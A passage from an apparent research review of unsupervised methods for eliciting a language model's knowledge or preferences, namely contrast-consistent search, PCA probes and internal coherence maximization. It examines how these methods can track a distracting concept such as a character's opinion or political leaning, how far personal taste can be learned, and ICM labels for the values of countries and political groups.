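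The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only detect concepts that lie along a direction in the activations, and a model is unlikely to have such a direction for whether the number of letters is even. Still, the proofs remove the reason for expecting CCS to find truth in particular. Which concept it finds, among those a linear probe can detect, depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

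### A character's opinion in place of the review's

To see what CCS finds, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on review sentiment whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added Alice's opinion, which they chose at random to be positive or negative. One text in each pair then ended by calling the review positive, and the other by calling it negative.

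CCS and PCA classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention Alice. Once it did, they predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained information about sentiment. When the researchers plotted the activations, the reviews separated most clearly by Alice's opinion and, within those groups, by sentiment.

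The probes may not have detected an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's word matches the last word of the text. The labels are useless for sentiment either way, but a probe that only matches words would be poor evidence for their prediction that later methods will have the same trouble. They expect this because a model that predicts human text well has to represent what many different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

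A subtler experiment gives better evidence, though its results are mixed. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text being tested. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla repeated Alice's wrong answers for companies, and the rest gave the right ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA mostly gave the right answers. In a model trained to follow instructions, accuracy stayed high with or without Alice's dislike of companies.

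A competing concept can arise even if no one plants it in the data. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested CCS on questions that give an event and ask which of two others is the more likely cause or result. CCS averaged 59 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Schouten and Bloem then solved directly for the directions along which the paired activations contrast most. The first direction seemed to track whether an option described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second picked the correct option 70 per cent of the time, so the model did represent the answer, but less prominently than pleasantness.

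They also trained probes on each half of the loss separately. On five data sets where CCS scores 87 to 100 per cent, probes trained on the confidence term scored 81 to 100 per cent, and probes trained on the consistency term scored 60 to 70 per cent. A probe can only give confident answers along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term favours prominent concepts. CCS works on ordinary data sets largely because the correct answer is usually what differs most between the two texts.

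### What mutual predictability rules out

Wen and colleagues accept the criticism of CCS and write that ICM addresses it by adding mutual predictability. This does rule out nearly all of the arbitrary patterns in the proof. Suppose a model labels 100 questions and can't work out the even-letters rule from examples. It then gives each of the rule's labels a probability of about 0.5, for a total log probability of about −69. If it gives each label in another set a probability of 0.95, the total is about −5. Both sets have the same CCS loss, but the second gets a much higher score under ICM.

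Mutual predictability doesn't rule out labels that follow Alice's opinion, because agreement with Alice is also a single concept that the model can infer. The model would only have to copy a word from the prompt to predict a hidden label, so these labels could even score higher than the sentiment labels, much as the sun labels could score higher than the labels for poem quality. Mutual predictability narrows the choice to labels that follow one concept, which may not be the one the developers intended.

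ICM's lead over CCS doesn't test the reply, because none of the three benchmarks contained a deliberately added competing concept. A result from Shrivastava and colleagues counts somewhat against the reply. They built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. They found this unsurprising in hindsight, because in a probe both methods push examples as far as possible from the boundary between true and false. If so, a probe of this kind would favour prominent concepts just as CCS does. But ICM uses labelled examples in a prompt, where the wording of the task also has some influence, so the result may not apply to it.

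A false belief that many people share and state consistently is a more worrying competitor than Alice. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on models trained on data that was half correct and half false. When all the errors followed one rule, a model preferred the correct answer to the false one in 47 per cent of pairs, which is roughly chance. The figure was 79 per cent when the errors followed two rules and 90 per cent when they followed ten. But the correct answers' share of the total probability didn't rise, so spreading the errors across more rules seems to have weakened each false answer without strengthening the true one. These models had only 3.5 million parameters, but the result fits a warning from Shrivastava and colleagues that simple unsupervised methods may fail where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong.

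*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers another answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Its probe compares the correct option in a multiple-choice question with the wrong ones, so anything that all the options share should cancel out. The standard version learns from questions that the model is known to answer correctly, which provide the labels that CCS lacks. A version without labels uses PCA on the differences between options. But comparing answers to the same question can't be enough by itself, because the Alice experiment also used PCA this way and the result still tracked her opinion, which doesn't cancel because it favours one of the answers.

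### Professors, politics and toxic comments

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. For the experiments on competing concepts, they used the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared three prompting methods (zero-shot, with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapped) with CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe. Only the easy-to-hard probe uses correct labels, and it is trained on an easier task, with statements about which of two numbers is larger.

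They also used prompts and probes with correct labels for the task itself, to show how well a method could do with full supervision. For the unsupervised probes, they chose whichever end of the scale gave the better result, as Burns and colleagues had done. This favors the probes, since a developer without correct labels couldn't make that choice.

Their mathematics task was to choose the more correct of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers then added a feature to one solution at random, so the feature did not indicate which solution was correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or was written in the past or future tense.

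The stated opinion of one character, the professor, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, far more than punctuation or tense did. Even so, the opinion only partly displaced correctness. A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. If a method that normally scored 80 per cent lost 10 points, it would have followed the professor on about a third of the problems and judged the rest as before.

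Some deference to a professor is also reasonable. In most text, a professor's answer to a school mathematics problem is good evidence, and nothing in the prompt reveals that this professor answers at random. The model may have been weighing evidence sensibly for the texts it learned from. This doesn't solve the developer's problem, because labels based on an authority's answers will repeat the authority's mistakes, and unsupervised labelling is meant to avoid relying on a fallible judge.

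The other two data sets needed no added features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. The prompt contained a question about either whether a statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing. With the question about leaning, the labels from every method matched leaning better than correctness. With the question about correctness, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched leaning better. These ensembles combine many directions instead of relying on the top one.

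Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning is more salient than correctness. The model may also often not know whether a politician's claim is accurate, while the claim's subject and wording tend to reveal the leaning. A model that knew more of the facts might do better with the same method. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and under either one the developer gets labels for political leaning instead of accuracy.

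Civil Comments is a collection of reader comments from news sites. The prompt stated either that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit, and the model had to judge the claim. When the claim was about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The displacement is less clear-cut than on LIAR, because some methods' labels matched both concepts about equally, and people might well call many sexually explicit comments toxic too.

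### How far the results apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM on any of these data sets. They used bootstrapped prompting instead, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it often produces labels of similar accuracy with far less computation. But that comparison used standard benchmarks, where no other concept competes with the intended one, and the two methods could behave differently when one does. Bootstrapping starts from zero-shot answers, which already reflect the wording of the task, while ICM starts from a few random labels and may accept changes that lower its score. ICM could therefore be more easily diverted to the competing concept, or it could recover from a bad start that bootstrapping would only reinforce.

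Even bootstrapped prompting, the substitute, gave mixed results. It followed political leaning on LIAR but avoided the general pattern on Civil Comments. The reason for the difference is unclear.

The study also did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, although ICM's best-known results come from fine-tuning on its labels. If the labels are fixed beforehand, fine-tuning would probably make little difference to the problem, because a model trained on labels that follow political leaning will tend to learn political leaning. Methods that alternate between labelling and training could do better or worse, and these experiments don't show which.

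### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

If the most prominent concept is the wrong one, the intended one may be only slightly less prominent. This was true for Schouten and Bloem's questions about cause and effect, and it is the idea behind ensembling, the first remedy that Canavan and colleagues tried. They added up the scores from either 128 or 256 directions, which were found by PCA or chosen at random.

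The directions were weighted by consensus, without labels. Each direction in turn labels the training set. If its labels match those of the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, it is added with a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is −1, which reverses its labels. This keeps the directions from cancelling one another out, but it can't identify the intended concept. If most directions partly reflect political leaning, the consensus will too.

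The other remedy adds correct labels from an easier task, in this case the number comparisons. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. Another weights each direction in an ensemble by how well it ranks true statements above false ones on the easy examples. A direction with a ranking score of 0.9, where chance is 0.5, gets about twenty times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

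Ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but didn't solve the problem on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues say that ensembles helped occasionally but not reliably, and that none of the combinations with easy labels was dependable either. Two further adjustments failed on the problems with the professor. Rescaling the directions in an ensemble to stop the most variable ones from dominating made accuracy worse. Grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which is meant to suppress distracting features, didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

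Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few concepts that behave like truth, in which case researchers could find them all and identify which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because separately representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text.

Easy labels can rule out a competing concept only if it disagrees with the intended one about the easy examples. A statement that 70 is larger than 50 involves no professor, so "the correct answer" and "the answer the professor gave, if there is one" fit the easy labels equally well. Examples in which a professor gets a simple sum wrong would distinguish the two concepts, but to write them, developers must already suspect that the labels might follow the professor's answers.

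## One person's taste

Wen and colleagues built their sun-poem test around an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the poems in pairs, and chose the prompts and filtered the results so that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". They asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better, and ICM scored at chance.

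The model failed because it had no sign that this reader cares about the sun. The preference itself was easy to understand, since a text search for the word "sun" would have labelled every pair correctly.

A score at chance also suggests that, in these poems, the model's usual idea of quality had little correlation with whether a poem was about the sun. ICM would have scored above 50 per cent without learning anything about the reader if Claude's sun poems had happened to be better than the others, and below 50 per cent if they had tended towards cliché.

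Sorting the pairs by the sun wouldn't have been enough either, because a reader who loves the sun and a reader who is sick of it would split the pairs the same way but with opposite labels. The method's labels could therefore have been entirely right or entirely wrong.

### Two readers, one set of labels

This problem isn't specific to Llama or to poems. Suppose that Ana always prefers the sun poem and Ben always prefers the other one.

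1. ICM's labels depend on the model, the inputs, the task description and the consistency rules, apart from random choices during the search.
2. Ana and Ben use the same model on the same poems, with the same rules and the same description, "judge which poem is better".
3. ICM therefore has no basis for giving them different labels, and one set has to serve both.
4. On every pair, Ana and Ben prefer different poems, so each label is right for one of them and wrong for the other.
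5. Their two accuracies therefore add up to 100 per cent.

If the labels match Ana's taste 70 per cent of the time, they match Ben's 30 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent whatever labels the search finds. A larger model, a longer search, zero-shot prompting or CCS can't raise that average, because none of them uses any information about the reader.

The second premise is the most likely to fail in practice. If Ana and Ben had each written the questions the model answered, their inputs would differ and might reveal something about their tastes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports some evidence of this from 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The topics and writing style of a user's questions helped predict which models that user would rank highly. The sun poems couldn't contain such clues, because Claude wrote all of them.

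Human labels don't remove the difficulty if developers pool them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on both users' choices scores the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user. ICM would more likely favor one style, since it rewards labels that follow a single pattern. The resulting reward model would suit one of the two users, but which one would be a matter of chance.

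### Taste that people partly share

Real readers seldom disagree about everything. If two people agree on 60 per cent of pairs, one set of labels can be right for both of them on those pairs. On the other 40 per cent, each label is right for only one of them, so their average accuracy there is 50 per cent. The best possible average over all pairs is then 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. The two readers' accuracies can still differ, since labels that always side with Ana would be right for her every time and for Ben 60 per cent of the time.

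Psychologists have measured how much of taste people share. They have people rate the same items more than once, then split the variance in the ratings into three parts. Differences between the items' average ratings count as shared taste. A person's departures from those averages count as private taste if they recur when the person rates the items again, and the remaining variance counts as noise.

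Hönekopp applied this approach to the attractiveness of faces in 2006. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, he found that only about half of the stable variance in ratings was shared between raters. The figure depended considerably on how varied the faces were. Earlier studies had looked at average ratings, which made people seem to agree broadly about attractiveness. The voice study found that preferences for voices were highly individual on every measure it used.

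Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's method with 95 women, who rated 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste made up 40 per cent of taste in faces and 75 per cent in the artworks. The researchers also told half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge as other people would. This changed the ratings of faces more than those of artworks, perhaps because people have less of a common standard for judging abstract art.

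*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar split for beauty ratings of a large, mixed set of images. Shared taste accounted for 19 per cent of the variance and private taste for 59 per cent. The remaining 22 per cent didn't recur when people rated the images again.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well labels could do if they reflected shared taste perfectly but used no information about the individual. Let s be the shared fraction of stable taste. If both parts of taste follow a bell curve, the labels pick the item that a randomly chosen person prefers with probability

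1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

| What people rated | Shared fraction of stable taste | Highest average accuracy from shared taste alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp) | about 50% | 75% |
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract artworks (Leder and colleagues) | 25% | 67% |
| Mixed images (*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*) | 24% | 66% |

Accuracy would be higher than this for somebody with conventional taste and lower for somebody with unusual taste. Without the table, a developer whose model scored 67 per cent on abstract art might conclude that it needed improving, when it had already learned everything that viewers have in common.

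### The most coherent sauce

Labels that fit together well can also suit fewer people than labels chosen one at a time. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the sauces that people put on burgers and fries. Apart from some tiny probabilities that they set to zero, a model in their example expects these combinations:

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
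| **Mayonnaise on fries** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Other on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it has the highest joint coherence, at log₂ 0.30 = −1.74 bits compared with −2.51 for each of the other four. But Qiu and colleagues point out that mayonnaise isn't the commonest choice for either food. Only 30 per cent of people put it on burgers, while 35 per cent use mustard, and on fries it trails ketchup by the same margin. ("Other" ties with mustard and with ketchup, so either would do for the comparison.)

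| Labels | Right on both foods | Right on one | Wrong on both | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both (most coherent) | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Mustard and ketchup (commonest for each food) | 17.5% | 35% | 47.5% | 35% |

The coherent answer is the better choice if only a perfect match counts. It is worse if developers care about the number of correct labels, as they do when they report accuracy, and it fails completely for 70 per cent of people. Coherence makes the labels look as if one person had given them. This helps when everyone would give the same answers, as with arithmetic, but with taste it applies one imaginary person's preferences to everyone.

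The effect is stronger under mutual predictability, the measure that ICM uses. Given mayonnaise on one food, the model assigns a probability of 1 to mayonnaise on the other, so mayonnaise on both gets the maximum score of zero. Each of the four combinations of mustard and ketchup gets −2 bits, because knowing the sauce on one food leaves mustard and ketchup equally likely on the other. These scores would be the same if mayonnaise lovers made up 3 per cent of people instead of 30, with the other four combinations sharing the rest equally. Joint coherence would then switch to one of the more common combinations, while mutual predictability would still choose mayonnaise. As with the two rules for judging poems, how likely a taste was to begin with has almost no effect on its score.

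Without any answers from a person, the best guess about their burger is right 35 per cent of the time. If the person first says what they put on their fries, the model can predict the burger with certainty in the 30 per cent of cases where the answer is mayonnaise, and has an even chance of being right in the rest. That one answer raises its accuracy on burgers to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65 per cent.

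### Was the task rigged?

In the poem experiment, the researchers withheld the one fact the model needed. If they had written "this reader prefers poems that mention the sun", Ana's and Ben's descriptions would have differed. Because the task was impossible by design, its result can't be used to estimate how often real tasks have this problem. How much a better description would help depends on whether the person can supply one.

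A reader who knows that she likes the sun can write that down and hardly needs ICM. The method could be more useful for a taste that is easy to describe but laborious to apply, such as a preference for sad poems without self-pity. Wen and colleagues suggest something similar for assistants, where people write down principles and ICM labels which of two responses follows them better. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, and Wen and colleagues concede that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. Even a clear description may not be enough, as Canavan and colleagues found with the politicians' statements.

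Other tastes show only in what people choose. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that people may not be aware enough of their preferences to put them into words. The team had a language model write a short description of each user, called a persona, from the user's choices between chatbot responses. They then compared the personas with what the users had said they most wanted from a chatbot. When the largest Llama model wrote the personas, another model judged 56 per cent of them to be a strong match for the right user's statement, and 46 to 47 per cent a match for a random user's. The personas therefore reflected what users said they wanted, but only slightly. The test doesn't show whether the personas were poor or whether people's statements were a poor guide to their choices.

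Choices are also ambiguous. A reader who picks a short, rhymed poem about the sun might have liked its length, its rhyme or its subject. Ryan and colleagues describe the same problem with chatbots, where a choice alone seldom shows whether the user cared about a response's content or its style.

A third possibility is that the person doesn't have a settled preference yet. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who label data for AI training often answer without one. Sometimes they have no preference at all, as when rating a routine greeting, which the paper calls a non-attitude. In other cases they construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The paper cites the psychologist Slovic (1995), who argued that people don't have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. In one well-known result,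 people chose A over B when comparing the two directly, then gave B the higher rating on a numerical scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay much the same over time and under different wordings, to predict what the person actually does, and to fit with the person's related attitudes. A constructed preference may pass some of these tests. The authors accept that somebody who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. With a non-attitude, there is no right label for ICM to miss. If Ana has never thought about poems and picks at random, a score of 50 per cent is the best that any method could get against her answers, and it would be no reflection on the method. (Moral and political questions can also lack a determinate answer, for different reasons.)

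### How many answers a person has to give

When a person has a taste but can't put it into words, the missing information has to come from that person. Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 possible tastes, such as "prefers poems about the sun" and "prefers poems that rhyme", all equally likely. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so nine answers can distinguish at most 512 tastes (2⁹), and ten can distinguish up to 1,024 (2¹⁰). The developer therefore needs at least ten answers to be sure of identifying the taste, even if the person never makes a mistake. Ten answers provide at most ten bits of information, which is roughly what the sun rule required in the earlier two-rule calculation.

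Reaching this minimum depends on asking good questions. If nearly every poem about the sun also rhymes, most pairs won't separate a taste for sun poems from a taste for rhyme, and the developer has to find the unusual pairs that do. Rare tastes take many more answers to identify than common ones. If half of all readers share one taste, a single well-chosen question might confirm it.

Noise raises the number of answers needed further. If a person's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, each carries 0.53 bits, and the minimum for reliable identification rises to about 19 answers. The image ratings give a more realistic accuracy. Since 22 per cent of their variance is not repeatable, a single choice between two random images would match the person's stable taste about 84 per cent of the time, again assuming bell curves. At that accuracy, it would take more than 25 answers to pick out one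 taste from 1,000.

ICM's ordinary procedure does not use such answers, but developers could hold them fixed while the search labels the rest. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tried this for groups, with four human answers for each, and accuracy rose for the personas on which ICM had done worst. It used fewer than ten answers partly because the pretrained model already makes predictions about how a group will answer. For one reader with an unusual taste, the model's predictions may help little or may favor the wrong answers.

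### Reward models from a few choices

Several teams have tried to learn a personal reward model from real people's choices. Ryan and colleagues worked with 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, an international data set with many questions about values and controversies. The typical Chatbot Arena user had made 7 choices between responses, and the typical PRISM participant had made 22. To focus the test on personal taste, the team kept only users with at least five choices and dropped comparisons on which five model judges mostly agreed.

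SynthesizeMe has a language model guess which response the user chose and explain why. It keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses and tests different sets of them on held-out choices by the same user. The model then writes a persona from the best set and selects the user's most informative past choices to include as examples in the prompt.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, this raised the accuracy of predicted choices from 57 to 62 per cent on Chatbot Arena and from 54 to 57 per cent on PRISM. Most of the gain came from the past choices, which scored 62 and 58 per cent on their own. Personas alone scored about 54 per cent on both data sets, no better than a prompt without any personal information. Demographic details didn't help this model on PRISM either. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, up to the 15 tested, and five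 were enough to beat the prompt without personal information.

Those gains look less impressive beside an ordinary reward model. Ryan and colleagues trained one on thousands of choices by many users, without personal information, and it scored 71 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 64 per cent on PRISM. Adding the SynthesizeMe prompts raised each score by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. A reward model can apparently learn a good deal from what other users like, even on comparisons selected for disagreement.

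*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ICM because its model also trains on labels it makes itself. The model first learns from each user's choices. It then scores a large pool of unlabelled responses, estimates which ones each user would like, and trains again on the confident estimates. The same response can therefore get different labels for different users, which isn't possible with ICM when the prompt contains nothing about the person.

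For new users who had each supplied 12 choices on Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues got 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 for a reward model without a personal part. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each new user, they got 70 per cent, compared with 64 or 65. Little of this gain came from the self-made labels. On the Reddit summaries, the labels added 1.3 to 1.8 points for users in the original training set and at most 0.6 for new ones. They also made results worse unless the team kept scores comparable between prompts. A user's choices show only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so a model could score one pair at 101 and 100 and the next at 1 and 0. It would then treat the rejected response in the first pair, with its score of 100, as something the user loved.

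Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a more direct test of whether the personal part adds anything. A reward model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, e, and scores it by weighting and adding them. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part v and a personal part d:

reward for user u = e · (v + dᵤ)

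Setting every d to zero removes only the personal part. On Community Alignment, a data set of choices from five countries, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for users who had made more than 200 choices. For 60 new users, learning a personal part from 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices was never more accurate than using the shared weights, and with five choices it was 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's did.

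| Real users | Typical choices per user | Accuracy without a personal part | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Ryan and colleagues, prompts) | 7 | 57% | 62% |
| PRISM (Ryan and colleagues, prompts) | 22 | 54% | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena, new users (Xu and colleagues) | 12 | 78% | 81% |
| Reddit summaries, new users (Xu and colleagues) | 50 | 64–65% | 70% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 225 | 67% | 67% |

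The method could find opposed tastes when they existed. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who often preferred opposite responses. A single shared set of weights predicted their choices with 52 per cent accuracy, while each user's own weights reached 91 per cent. This is close to the case of Ana and Ben, and it shows how much a person's own choices can add when tastes conflict. The method also found opposed preferences that the team planted in the PRISM data, so there was enough data to detect a strong preference. The team cautions that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model's numbers represent poorly.

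The studies used different people and tasks, so both the positive and negative results could be right. The comparison by Eldagla and colleagues is cleaner, though, because Xu and colleagues compared their model with a separately trained impersonal one, and some of their model's lead may come from learning the general standard better. Eldagla and colleagues' model beat the original reward model by three points, and the whole gain came from the shared weights.

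They also found a fault in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code formatted the rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify them without any information about the user. Correcting this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98 per cent to 59. Xu and colleagues' scores for real users are far below 98, so their results show no sign of the same fault.

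The missing personal part is hard to reconcile with the large private share of taste in art, or with *Personalized Benchmarking*, which found an average correlation of only 0.04 between individual users' rankings of models and the overall ranking. The 0.04 probably overstates the differences, because one person's choices give a very noisy ranking of many models, and a second way of computing the rankings from the same data gave a correlation of 0.43. Art is also an imperfect comparison, because chatbot responses differ in accuracy and clarity, which nearly everyone values, and abstract paintings don't. Some of the choices may not reflect a stable taste, since Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistency in people's answers on PRISM.

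## The values of groups and countries

ICM can label the same question differently for "people from Brazil" and "people from Japan" because the task description names the group. The model lacked such information about Ana and Ben. Its training data also includes polls, news reports and arguments about what Brazilians think, but nothing about Ana.

A persona also changes what the model has to judge. "Should women have equal rights with men?" is a moral question, but the claim "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'" is about a survey result. A model can predict that result even if its own answer to the question would be different. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng used ICM to label claims like the one about Brazil. This task is closer to TruthfulQA than to the sun poems because it has an answer key and the training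 text may contain the answers.

### Examples of a group's answers without asking the group

Mahbub and colleagues wanted to steer an assistant towards a group's values by showing it examples of the group's answers. For each persona, they ran ICM on the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to label a set of claims. They then put the labelled claims into a prompt for the version trained to follow instructions and had it judge new claims about the same persona. They did not fine-tune either model.

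The team used 180 survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with answers from all 13 chosen countries. They kept only questions with two or three possible answers, because five-point scales were hard to turn into true-or-false claims. OpinionQA covers political and social questions in the United States, and its personas were Democrats, Republicans and Independents. On both data sets, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the group's most common answer.

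In Persona-Tailoring, the task is to predict which of two chatbot responses a type of user would prefer, such as someone who wants brief facts or an empathetic coach. On these first three data sets, the team split the data into four parts and tested on each part in turn, using examples from the other three. In OvertonBench, the assistant writes answers to contentious political questions after reading answers that ICM picked as typical of a political group. Another language model then scores how well each new answer represents the group.

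| Data set | What the assistant has to produce | With ICM labels | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | A country's most common answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | A political group's most common answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | The response that a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | An answer that represents a political group, scored up to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

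Without any examples, the assistant scored 63.9 per cent on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5 per cent on OpinionQA. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a thesis from the same project, reports the same OpinionQA scores. Its Persona-Tailoring scores are slightly lower, at 77.4 per cent with ICM labels and 78.0 per cent with gold labels.

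These scores measure the assistant's answers to new questions. The accuracy of the labels themselves on GlobalOpinionQA ranged from 72 per cent for Pakistan to 89 per cent for Germany. On average, about a fifth of the labels in the country examples were wrong, but the assistant did as well with them as with gold labels. With either set, it misjudged more than a quarter of the new claims on GlobalOpinionQA.

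On OvertonBench, the examples helped most where the assistant had scored lowest without them. Its score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while its score for Democrats rose only from 4.75 to 4.80.

### Equally accurate labels that fit together less well

To find out why labels with so many errors worked as well as correct ones, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels for the same claims. They changed ICM's labels at random within each persona, keeping the share of correct labels within half a percentage point of the original. If ICM had labelled 80 of 100 claims correctly, the altered set also had about 80 correct labels, but its errors were on different claims and no longer formed a pattern.

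ICM's labels did better on all four data sets, by about eight points on the two surveys, according to the paper's main text. The team repeated the comparison with six models from three families, and ICM's labels did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and data set. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels.

The gap on GlobalOpinionQA may be about five points rather than eight. According to the main text, the altered labels matched the assistant's score without examples, 63.9 per cent, but in the paper's detailed results they scored 67.0. The two sets of labels tied in one of the four parts of the data.

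The comparison also can't show whether ICM's errors do less harm because its labels are coherent or because the model already assigns those errors high probability. Wen and colleagues' test with randomly flipped labels has the same limitation. The assistant here is the same base model with more training, so a random error is more likely than an ICM error to contradict what it learned about the country, which makes it rely less on all the examples.

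A fairer test would use labels that are consistent with one another but that the model wouldn't already give. For example, the researchers could look for another country whose majorities agree with Brazil's on 80 per cent of questions, and present its answers as Brazil's. If these labels led to better results than labels with random errors, coherence itself would explain more of the performance.

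### Where the examples failed to help

The averages combine very different results for different groups. With ICM's examples, accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. It rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

ICM labelled about 90 per cent of claims correctly for each of the two parties but only 76 per cent for Independents. The model has almost certainly seen plenty of text about American politics, so a lack of text probably doesn't explain the gap. Party members share a platform that journalists describe constantly, while Independents have in common mainly that they don't identify with either party. There may be no pattern of opinion among Independents for the model to find, and their most common answer may often lead by only a narrow margin.

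The results also depended on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, ICM's examples gave worse results than no examples on three of the four data sets. The team takes this as a sign that the method needs a base model with some minimum ability. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama fully matched gold labels, while the other models mostly recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain from gold labels.

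### Asking people where the model is least certain

Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results for some countries to sparse or unrepresentative training text. To improve these results, they first label the claims with ICM. They then find the label that the model predicts with the least confidence given all the other labels, replace it with the correct human answer, and run ICM again with that answer fixed. They do this once in each of the four parts of the data, so each country needs four human answers. They describe these experiments as simulations, so the answers probably came from the existing survey rather than new interviews.

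They tried the repair on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, which they identify as the three countries with the lowest scores. For comparison, they also chose questions at random or by active learning, which here meant choosing those on which the assistant was least confident.

| Accuracy on new claims after four human answers | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which ICM was least certain | 76% | 61% | 70% |
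| Questions chosen by active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Questions chosen at random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

The paper reports a gain of 33 points for Nigeria from "a roughly even baseline", but these are inconsistent. Nigeria ended at 70 per cent, so a rise of 33 points means it started at 37, well below even. If it started near 53, it rose by only 17 points, which is an increase of about 33 per cent. A start at 37 would also be odd given that ICM had labelled 77 per cent of Nigeria's claims correctly without human help.

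Britain is the clearest problem for the sparse-data explanation. Training text that is largely in English surely includes a great deal about British opinion, yet Britain was among the three worst countries. Pakistan was not among them, although its labels were the least accurate. An appendix to the paper also reports that ICM's examples brought the largest gains on GlobalOpinionQA where the assistant had been weakest without them, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that underrepresented groups benefit least. The team did not measure how much training text there was about each country, so the explanation remains a guess.

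Chance may account for some of the pattern. The published percentages imply about 100 claims per country (Nigeria's label accuracy of 76.92 per cent, for example, is 80 out of 104). With so few claims, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The three lowest of thirteen such scores will also tend to rise in a repeat of the experiment, even without human answers. The advantage over active learning was only four points in Britain and seven in Indonesia, so neither result is strong evidence that the team's way of choosing questions is better.

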